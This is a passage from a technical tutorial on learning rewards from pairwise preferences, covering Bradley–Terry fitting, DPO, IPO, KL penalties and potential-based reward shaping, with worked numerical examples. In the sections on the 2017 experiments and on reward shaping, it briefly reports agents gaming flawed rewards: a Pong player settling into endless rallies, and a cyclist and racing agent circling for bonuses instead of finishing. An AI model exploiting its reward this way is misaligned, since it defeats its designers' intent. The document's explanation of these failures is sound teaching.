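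Suppose that A beats B in all 100 of their comparisons, and that these are the only data. The log-likelihood is 100 ln σ(z), which is −69 at z = 0, −0.67 at z = 5 and −0.005 at z = 10. It rises with z and never reaches a maximum, so z has no finite estimate.

The mathematician Lester Ford worked out the general condition in 1957. It uses a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten at least once. As Han and colleagues state the theorem, a finite and unique estimate exists if and only if this graph is "strongly connected", meaning that a path of arrows leads from every response to every other one. The estimate is unique only once a convention fixes the free constant, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that the condition is the same for a wide range of conventions, such as making the rewards sum to zero.

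The condition is necessary because, without it, we can split the responses into two groups such that no response in the lower group has ever beaten one in the upper group. Raising all rewards in the upper group by the same amount leaves the gaps within each group unchanged and makes every observed result between the groups more likely. If there are any such results, the likelihood keeps rising however large the gap between the groups becomes. If there are none, the likelihood doesn't change, and, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out, no amount of further data of the same kind can rank the groups against each other.

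If the graph is strongly connected, a very large gap between any two rewards makes some observed win almost impossible. For instance, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each, then at least one of these results becomes very improbable when any two of the rewards are far apart. Once we fix the constant, the log-likelihood therefore falls towards minus infinity in every direction, and since it is also strictly concave, it has exactly one maximum.

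The condition holds if the pairs in which each response has beaten the other at least once connect all the responses. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) bounds the chance that this fails by summing each pair's chance of a one-sided result. In the three-response example, the bound is 37% with ten comparisons per pair and about three in a million with 100. Nearly all of the bound comes from A and C, the most unequal pair.

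Datasets for language models fall far short of this standard. Sun and colleagues contrast them with chatbot leaderboards, where people made 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. A typical preference dataset has two responses per prompt and one comparison between them. If each response's reward were a separate free parameter, fitting the data would push the gap between the two rewards in every pair to infinity.

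Fitting works only because the rewards of different responses depend on the same parameters. A network that scores responses by their features can learn, from comparisons on thousands of prompts, that people prefer a correct answer to an evasive one, for example, and can then score a response that nobody has compared. The weights can still grow without limit if some combination of features predicts every choice perfectly. Developers limit this by penalising large weights or stopping training early, and Lambert reports that the most common practice is to go through the data only once.

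### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues applied this loss to deep reinforcement learning in the experiments that included the backflipping robot, using a clip's total reward in place of r(y). If a person judged two clips equally good, each counted as half a win. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so they replaced σ(z) with 0.9σ(z) + 0.05. A single mistaken answer can then add at most ln 20 ≈ 3 to the loss.

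"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games whose true rewards were known but hidden from the system. On the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons per task were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were mixed on the Atari games, which used 5,500 human comparisons each. On the driving game Enduro, the system did better than the same algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. On Qbert, it failed to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

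In one variation, all the comparisons came from the start of training, and the reward network learned only part of the true reward. On Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. The early clips contained little of the play that the later policy produced, so the network had to extrapolate to estimate its value.

### What the loss recovers when the model is wrong

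The analysis so far assumes that some reward generated the choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the data instead in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* For each pair of responses to a prompt, let ω be the probability that a person prefers the first. This probability is defined even if no reward explains it.

A reward fits them all exactly if and only if there is a positive number h(x, y) for each response such that the odds in every comparison are a ratio of these numbers:

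ω/(1 − ω) = h(x, y)/h(x, y′).

The proof uses the identity σ(z)/σ(−z) = eᶻ. If a reward r fits, we can set h = eʳ, and if h exists, we can set r = ln h. For three responses, the condition is that the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. In the running example, the product is 2.70 × 2.70 = 7.31 and the observed odds are 88/12 = 7.33, so the model fits almost perfectly. If A had beaten C only 60 times, the observed odds would be 1.5, and no reward could match all three results.

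Pukdee and colleagues then show that training in such a case projects the true preferences onto the nearest ones, in average KL divergence, that the Bradley–Terry model can represent. For a pair with true probability ω and predicted probability q, the average loss is −ω ln q − (1 − ω) ln(1 − q), which equals the entropy of ω plus the KL divergence of the true probabilities (ω, 1 − ω) from the predicted ones (q, 1 − q). The entropy does not depend on the reward, so minimising the loss minimises the average KL divergence over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

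Suppose that, in 100 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 73 times, B beats C 73 times and A beats C 60 times. The best-fitting rewards have gaps of 0.46, 0.46 and 0.93, which predict 61, 61 and 72 wins. They give the right favourite in every pair, but they make the preference for A over C the strongest when it is actually the weakest. If A and C are compared ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.46 to 0.24, although people's preferences are the same. The choice of pairs affects the precision of the estimate and, when the model is wrong, also the value it converges to.

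Some ways of collecting data guarantee a good fit. Suppose that one source produces the winning responses and another, independently, produces the losing ones, with probabilities p₊(y | x) and p₋(y | x). Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model then holds exactly, with

r(x, y) = ln(p₊(y | x)/p₋(y | x)).

For example, if the first source produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the second produces each with probability 1/3, the reward gaps are 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C. This applies to synthetic datasets in which a strong model writes the winners and a weak one writes the losers. The learned reward then measures how characteristic a response is of the strong model, which may differ from how good the response is.

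Editing a bad response into a good one makes the two responses dependent. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model may not fit, though dependent data can still satisfy the condition on the odds.

They tested the projection result on artificial data that did not fit the Bradley–Terry model. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the typical error in the reward, measured against the nearest Bradley–Terry reward, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 on data that did fit the model.

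### Margin and connectivity

Even when the model is right, the data may be too few or badly chosen. A learned reward ranks two responses correctly if its error in the reward gap between them is smaller than the true gap, or "margin". The error depends on what Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity, which is the smallest value a certain ratio takes for any two candidate reward functions. The numerator is the mean squared difference between the reward gaps the two functions predict on the training pairs. The denominator is the average variance, across responses to the same prompt, of the difference between the two functions' rewards on the test distribution.

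If people compare A and B but never C, for instance, two candidate reward functions that differ only in C's reward predict the same gaps on the training pairs. The ratio is then zero, and the data don't constrain C's reward. When every response has its own free reward, connectivity is a standard measure of how well the comparisons link the responses in the comparison graph.

The two quantities combine in a lower bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs in the right order. With high probability, and for any threshold k above 0,

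accuracy ≥ P(margin ≥ k) − D × complexity/(k² × connectivity),

where D is a constant and the complexity term grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks with the number of comparisons. A higher k reduces the second term but leaves out more of the close pairs.

In experiments with 16 artificial items, spacing the true scores evenly without changing their order made the order easier to learn, especially from small samples. Varying the losing responses showed that low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, though high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the losing responses to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

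Pukdee and colleagues also trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, using fixed features from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested all four on prompts from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, with labels from a separate reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
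| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets have low connectivity because they emphasise safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. SHP does better than both even though its margins are smaller. But four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of its connectivity.

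When two responses differ greatly in reward, the better one almost always wins, so comparing them makes their order clear but gives little information about the size of the gap. A comparison at a gap of 5 carries only a thirtieth as much information about the gap as one at a gap of 1. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses of similar quality if the aim is to estimate rewards accurately.

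### Coverage and pessimism

What matters in the end is the policy that the reward produces. Zhu and colleagues study this for linear rewards, θ · φ(x, y), with d features and n comparisons. Let θ̂ be the maximum likelihood estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, and setting aside a small correction for directions that the data do not cover at all,

typical error in the gaps ≤ (C/κ) √((d + ln(1/δ))/n).

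The left side is the root-mean-square difference between the reward gaps predicted by θ̂ and the true gaps, over the pairs that people compared. C is a universal constant. κ becomes very small if rewards can be large, because comparisons with nearly certain outcomes carry little information. Four times as much data halves the bound, and twice as many features require roughly twice as much data to keep the same bound.

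The bound concerns the pairs in the dataset, but a policy may give responses unlike any of them. To bound its regret, Zhu and colleagues multiply the right side by a coverage term,

‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ* − v)‖.

Here φ* is the average feature vector of the best policy's responses, v is a reference vector that the designer can choose, such as the most common feature vector in the data, and Σ is the average of the outer products of the feature differences. The term measures how far φ* is from v, giving more weight to directions that the comparisons rarely tested.

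In the three-response example, each response is its own feature and v is B's feature vector. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the coverage term is √2 ≈ 1.4. If only 1% of comparisons are between A and B and the rest are between B and C, the term is 10. The same guarantee then requires 50 times as many comparisons, because the best response, A, rarely appears in the data.

This guarantee does not apply to the policy that always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which that policy has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however large the dataset. The policy can fail in a similar way in the three-response example. Suppose people compare A with B 999 times and B with C once. C is the worst response, but it has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood puts C as far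 above B as the limits on the reward allow. Unless those limits are tight, the policy then always answers C and has a regret of 2, so its expected regret is at least 0.54. More comparisons of A with B would not reduce it.

The solution is to be pessimistic, which means calculating the lowest expected reward for each policy that is consistent with the data, and choosing the policy for which it is highest. After 999 comparisons, A is almost certainly at least 0.8 better than B. One win is much weaker evidence about C, which would still win 5% of the time if it were 2.9 worse than B. A pessimistic policy therefore answers A. Zhu and colleagues prove that the regret of such a policy falls in proportion to 1/√n in their four-response problem, and that no method can do better by more than a constant factor across problems with similar coverage.

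The calculation is practical for linear rewards but not for large neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalising a policy for moving away from the original model, as InstructGPT did, serves a similar purpose because it discourages responses that the data do not cover. The same theory suggests next collecting the comparisons whose feature differences the existing data cover worst. Christiano and colleagues had earlier tried a rough version of this by asking people to compare clips on which several reward networks disagreed, and found that on some tasks it worked worse than choosing clips at random.

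### Is the order enough?

The Bradley–Terry model estimates the gaps between rewards, but a system that picks the best of several responses needs only their order. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that the model is a reasonable choice but not a necessary one. They call a learned reward order-consistent if it is an increasing function of the true reward, which means that the same response ranks highest under both. They also prove that if annotators are more often right when the gap in true reward is larger, a model that agrees with nearly all of their choices will put nearly all pairs in the true order. This result does not require the logistic curve, but it is informative only when annotators are rarely wrong.

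Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison. The log-odds of winning serve as the reward. In the three-response example, A wins 161 of its 200 comparisons, B wins 100 and C wins 39, so the rewards are 1.42, 0 and −1.42. The order is right, but the gaps are over 40% too large. The method also depends on responses facing opponents of similar overall quality, because a mediocre response compared only with bad ones would win most of its comparisons. Sun and colleagues tested both approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, with six language models and two datasets, and found classifiers to be an effective alternative.

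Choosing between uncertain outcomes requires more than the order of their rewards. Suppose A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. An even chance of A or C then has the same expected reward as B. Squaring the rewards keeps their order but gives the even chance twice the expected reward of B. Likewise, a robot's return is a sum of rewards over many steps, and applying an increasing function to each reward can change which of two returns is larger.

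A single choice shows which response a person prefers but not by how much. In the three-response example, repeated comparisons showed the strength of each preference, because 88 wins out of 100 imply a larger gap than 73. When people compare each pair only once, the reward model has to infer strength from similar comparisons elsewhere in the data. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) adds other evidence of strength, such as how quickly the annotator answered, since people tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. In tests on artificial data with simulated response times, it matched a standard Bradley–Terry model using only 61% to 83% of the comparisons.

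## From a reward to a policy: the KL penalty and direct preference optimisation

Once developers have fitted a reward model, they train a policy on it with a KL penalty. Without the penalty, the policy in the three-response example would always answer A. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and a policy that pursues the score alone can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. For a single prompt, the objective is

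J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This section derives the policy that maximises the objective, then a way to train that policy without a separate reward model. A later section covers how well the penalty protects against a faulty reward.

### The best policy under the penalty

The derivation follows a proof in Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Dividing the objective by β and writing out the KL divergence gives

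J(π)/β = Σ π(y) [r(y)/β − ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = Σ π(y) ln(π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / π(y)).

The quantities π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) are positive but do not generally add up to 1. Let Z be their sum, and divide each by Z to get a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting π* into the previous line gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique best policy.

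Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so it produces the worst response, C, most often. With β = 1, the three products are 0.2e² = 1.478, 0.3e = 0.815 and 0.5. Their sum is Z = 2.793, and dividing by it gives probabilities of 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 |
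| Best at β = 5 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Best at β = 1 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Best at β = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

At β = 1, the best policy scores 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03 on the penalised objective. Always answering A scores 2 − ln 5 = 0.39, which is worse than the reference policy's 0.70.

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. So developers approximate π* with reinforcement learning. They sample responses from the current policy, score each response y as r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

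### The formula as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the results to sum to 1. The formula for π* does the same, with the reference policy as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood. In the example, the prior odds of A against C are 0.2 to 0.5, or 0.4. At β = 1 the likelihood ratio is e² = 7.39, so the posterior odds are 2.96, which matches 0.53 to 0.18. Halving β squares the likelihood ratio, as if the same evidence had arrived twice, and raises the odds to 21.8.

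On this reading, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a form of approximate Bayesian inference, because J/β is (up to a constant) the evidence lower bound that statisticians maximise when they can't compute a posterior exactly. It also follows that a response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability however high its reward. The analogy is limited because the designer chooses β, which sets the strength of the evidence.

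### Training on comparisons directly

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula can be solved for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

The troublesome term, β ln Z(x), depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from the gap between two rewards:

r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) = β ln(π*(y₊ | x)/π_ref(y₊ | x)) − β ln(π*(y₋ | x)/π_ref(y₋ | x)).

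Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes this gap into the reward-model loss. If z is the right-hand side with the policy being trained in place of π*, the loss for a comparison is again −ln σ(z), but the parameters are now those of the language model. Training needs no separate reward model, no sampling and no estimate of Z.

The quantity β ln(π/π_ref) is the policy's "implicit reward". For the best policy at β = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are ln(0.529/0.2) = 0.973, ln(0.292/0.3) = −0.027 and ln(0.179/0.5) = −1.027. Successive values differ by 1, as the original rewards do, and adding ln Z = 1.027 to each recovers the original rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Minimising the DPO loss on the 300 comparisons from the previous section, where the fitted gaps were 0.995, gives probabilities of 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18, which match the best policy's to two decimal places.

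The gradient for one comparison is

−β(1 − σ(z)) × (∇ ln π(y₊ | x) − ∇ ln π(y₋ | x)).

This is the reward model's gradient with the implicit reward in place of r. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without the weighting factor 1 − σ(z).

In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as proximal policy optimisation. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for proximal policy optimisation. Researchers still adapt the method. *FestDPO* (2026), for example, applies it to models that generate their output in a few steps.

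### What the equivalence requires

DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same optimum under certain conditions, which do not require preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that any reward has the same loss on the comparisons as its optimal policy has under DPO, whatever process generated the data. So if some reward minimises the reward-model loss, its optimal policy minimises the DPO loss. The Bradley–Terry assumption still affects what the shared optimum means, because when no reward fits the preferences, both methods end up with the policy for the nearest preferences that a reward can represent.

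The equivalence does require three other things:

- The comparisons and the reference policy must cover the responses that matter.
- A finite reward must minimise the loss.
- The policy class must be rich enough to contain π* for every reward the method might need.

To see why coverage matters, suppose people compare only A and B. At β = 1, the DPO loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities at 1.81 but doesn't constrain the probability of C, so the policies (0.53, 0.29, 0.18) and (0.06, 0.04, 0.90) both minimise the loss. The comparisons don't determine C's score in a reward model either. But if the model's scores are limited to the range from 0 to 2, the formula for π* keeps the probability of C between 0.18 and 0.81, because the penalty applies to every response the policy produces, including those nobody compared.

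*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a theorem by Song and colleagues that makes this difference precise. Methods like DPO that learn from a fixed set of comparisons need data that cover every candidate policy, whereas online reinforcement learning needs data that cover only the best one. Song and colleagues also proposed a hybrid that uses the DPO loss on the fixed data and measures the KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy.

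The form of the penalty also matters. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. When a policy makes a response 100 times more likely than the reference does, the KL penalty for that response is β ln 100 ≈ 4.6β, while a chi-squared penalty grows in proportion to the ratio itself. The paper constructs a problem with poor coverage in which DPO converges exponentially more slowly than the chi-squared version, even with the best choice of β.

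### When people always agree

If A beats B in every comparison, the fitted reward gap is infinite, as the previous section showed. In DPO the gap is β times a log-ratio of probabilities, so the log-ratio must also be infinite. The probability of B therefore goes to zero, however large the KL penalty β is.

A sample can be unanimous even when the population is not. If 80% of people prefer A to B, three people chosen at random will all prefer A 51% of the time. A typical preference dataset has only one comparison per pair, so the sample for each pair is always unanimous.

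Two-stage RLHF has some accidental protection. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that developers regularise reward models, so the fitted reward gaps stay finite. Suppose the fitted gap is 5 between two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. With β = 5, the resulting policy chooses the better response with probability σ(1) = 0.73, whereas a policy trained to convergence with DPO chooses it every time.

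Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with the probability that a response is preferred to one drawn at random from the distribution that supplied the data. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains that because this probability is at most 1, it cannot overwhelm the KL term the way DPO's unbounded implicit reward can. The formula for the best policy still applies, with win probabilities in place of rewards.

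Suppose two responses, A and B, are equally likely under both the reference and the data distribution, and A always beats B. A random opponent is A half the time, which counts as an even contest, and B half the time, so A has a win probability of 3/4 and B has 1/4. The best policy gives A a probability of σ(0.5/β), which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. As β grows, the policy approaches the reference.

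IPO can also learn directly from comparisons. Let h be the log of π(y₊)π_ref(y₋)/(π(y₋)π_ref(y₊)), which measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the chosen response. The loss is

(h − 1/(2β))².

The target comes from counting each comparison in both orders. A comparison counts as 1 from the winning side, which corresponds to a shift of 1/β, and as 0 from the losing side, which corresponds to no shift. The best compromise is halfway between them, at 1/(2β). Unlike the DPO loss, this loss rises again if h exceeds the target.

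Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both losses on three responses, with one comparison per pair: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. Over ten runs of 18,000 steps, DPO always converged to answering A, whatever the value of β. IPO stayed close to the reference when β was large. For a uniform reference and β = 1, the IPO loss is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. These are toy problems, and the researchers left tests on language models to future work.

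Because the bounded target is relative to the reference, a policy can have zero IPO loss and still favour the rejected response, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. In the three-response example, the reference makes C 2.5 times as likely as A. If people prefer A and β is 1, the target shift of 0.5 multiplies A's odds against C by only 1.65, which leaves C about 1.5 times as likely. The same happens at the KL-penalised optimum when β is large, as the β = 5 row of the table above shows.

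### When the policy has too few parameters

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can give each response any probability. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then projects the true reward onto the implicit rewards that the policy class can express. This projection weights each pair of responses in proportion to how often people compared it, as also happens when a reward model cannot fit the data.

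Their counterexample uses the rewards of the three-response example and a uniform reference. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. Raising B's probability therefore lowers A's. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between B and C. People choose B 73% of the time, so the implicit reward gap between B and C, which is βθ, should be 1. At β = 1 this gives θ = 1, and the probabilities of A, B and C become 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. B is now more likely than A, and the policy's expected reward has fallen from 1 to 0.85, even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

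Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model does better with the same one-parameter policy. It maximises the penalised objective at θ ≈ −1, which gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.09 and 0.25 and an expected reward of 1.42. DPO also moves in the right direction if people compare all three pairs equally often. The failure requires a mismatch between the policies that the parameter can represent and the pairs that the dataset compares most often. The uniform reference covers every response, so this coverage alone does not prevent the failure.

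Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a free number to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. It restricts these numbers to combinations that would not change the solution of two-stage RLHF when β is large. In the example, the true rewards (2, 1, 0) are the sum of (0.5, −0.5, 0), which the policy can express, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which the free numbers supply.

They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model initially answered 25.4% of the questions correctly. They trained it on general chat comparisons from UltraFeedback in one version of the test, and on comparisons made from MMLU-Pro questions in the other.

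| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

The results fit the theory, though they don't isolate misspecification as the cause, because AuxDPO also has two extra trainable numbers for every comparison.

A milder, fairly common failure is called "likelihood displacement". The DPO loss depends only on how the two responses' probabilities change relative to each other, so both can fall while the loss improves. Starting from the reference (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), suppose a comparison favours A over B and training moves the policy to (0.10, 0.05, 0.85). At β = 1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.29, although A is now half as likely. The lost probability has gone to C, which was not part of the comparison. Gopalan and colleagues credit Pal and colleagues and Razin and colleagues with showing in 2024 that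 individual DPO training steps can have this effect. In Gopalan and colleagues' own counterexample the outcome is worse, because the better response becomes less likely while a worse one becomes more likely.

### Why reinforcement learning still helps

The original form of DPO is offline, meaning that it learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Online methods generate new responses from the current policy during training and score them with a reward model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why online methods usually do better. It proves that the two approaches have the same optimum when the reward models and policies can express the same rewards and π* is available. The reward model learns from the same comparisons as offline DPO, so it cannot add information about people's preferences beyond what those comparisons contain.

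Their experiments used Pythia language models and the Reddit summarisation task. To rule out differences between algorithms, they trained both the offline and online versions with the DPO loss, using the same starting model and training settings. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model fitted to the same comparisons, and treated the best and worst as a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they varied the amount of data.

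Several explanations for online training's advantage over offline DPO fit the results poorly. Both used the same KL penalty, so a better penalty cannot explain the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples make the optimisation easier. Online training still improved on offline DPO when all the original comparisons came from a single model, so the advantage does not depend on a reward model's ability to use more varied data.

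Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards, despite having the same starting point and data. Swamy and colleagues suggest this is because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model scores the whole text and can check whether it contains the main point. A policy has to choose one token at a time, so its probabilities must reflect how good the possible continuations are. On this account, the comparisons are enough to learn a fairly simple reward model, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that score well under such a model.

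If this explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. To test this, Swamy and colleagues first limited summaries to two words, which leaves almost no planning, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. They then replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human-written summary. To predict that score accurately, a reward model must encode the reference summary, and a policy that encodes it could simply copy it. Online training gave no improvement in this case. These are good tests because the other explanations do not obviously predict either result, but they cover only one task and one family of models. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against its rivals.

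### Accurate rewards that train slowly

Reinforcement learning also depends on the variance of the reward model's scores over the responses that the current policy produces. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this reward variance. Accuracy does not measure it, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no reward variance.

To see why variance matters, suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each response, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the logit of y is

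π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

If all the likely responses have nearly the same reward, the second factor is small for each of them. An unlikely response may have a very different reward, but its π(y) is small. The policy therefore hardly changes.

For example, add a fourth response D to the three-response example. It is nonsense that the reference policy almost never produces. Consider two reward models with scores between −1 and 1:

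| Reward model | A | B | C | D | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −1 | 6 of 6 | 0.00006 |
| Flawed | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 5 of 6 | 0.27 |

A small training step from the reference (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) raises the expected true reward about 22 times as much with the flawed model as with the accurate one. The KL penalty does not affect this comparison, because its gradient is zero at the reference. Nearly all of the accurate model's range separates D from the rest, which does not help a policy that never produces D.

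Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the true reward and the learned one, and to language models in general. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps. For policies with a separate logit for each response, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that misranks almost every pair.

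Because the variance depends on the policy's own responses, the best reward model for one language model can be a poor choice for another. Reward model leaderboards are therefore of limited use to developers, since most measure accuracy on a fixed set of responses. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a learned reward could give better results than training on the true reward if the learned reward had a higher variance. However, the theorems are about the speed of training, so a flawed reward that helps at first may still lead to a worse policy if training continues.

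## Which rewards are equivalent, and how to measure the distance between them

A reward that eventually leads to the right policy can still be slow to train on. Reward shaping, an old technique in reinforcement learning, addresses this by adding bonuses for progress, but the bonuses can change the task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. When they rewarded it for approaching the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, it learned to ride in circles. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* describes a racing-game agent that also went in circles instead of finishing the course.

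### A profitable loop

Suppose a cyclist can be in one of three places, Far, Near or Goal. From Far the only move is to Near. From Near the cyclist can go on to Goal, where the ride ends, or back to Far. Reaching Goal earns 1, every other move earns 0, and γ is 0.8. Starting at Far, riding straight to Goal has a return of 0.8, and circling forever between Far and Near has a return of 0.

Suppose the designer now adds a bonus of 1 for every move towards the goal. Riding straight there earns 1 + 0.8 × (1 + 1) = 2.6. Circling earns the bonus at every second step, for a total of 1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + … = 2.78, so the best policy never reaches the goal. Any bonus below about 0.82 would have been harmless in this example, but the designer has to solve the task to find that out.

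A penalty of 1 for riding away nearly fixes the problem, but it comes one step after the bonus, so discounting shrinks it to 0.8. Each loop from Far still gains 0.2, and circling forever earns 0.56.

### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Choose any function Φ of the state, known as a potential, with Φ = 0 wherever the task ends. For each move from state s to state s′, add

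γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole trajectory, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Most terms in the sum cancel, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. The first term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the total approaches −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the trajectory started, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. It therefore preserves the ranking of all policies in every environment with the same discount factor.

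To repair the example, let Φ be minus the number of moves to the goal, so Φ is −2 at Far, −1 at Near and 0 at Goal.

| | True reward | With the approach bonus | With potential shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far to Near | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Near to Goal | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Near to Far | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Return from riding straight to Goal | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Return from circling | 0 | 2.78 | 2 |

Shaping raises both returns by 2, which is −Φ(Far), so riding straight to the goal is again better by 0.8.

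Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other addition is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. The reason is easiest to see in a deterministic environment. Suppose an addition F is the only reward, and let V(s) be the highest return from s. If every action in every state were optimal, then F + γV(s′) would equal V(s) for every move, and F would be potential shaping with Φ = −V. So if F is not potential shaping, some action in some state has a lower return under F than the best action there. Now let the true reward be a small positive amount for that action in that state and zero for everything else. The best policy for the true reward takes the action. But if the amount is small enough, it doesn't offset the lower return under F, and a policy that is optimal for the sum of the two rewards avoids the action. An addition of another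 form can therefore be safe for a particular true reward, as the small approach bonus was, but not for all of them.

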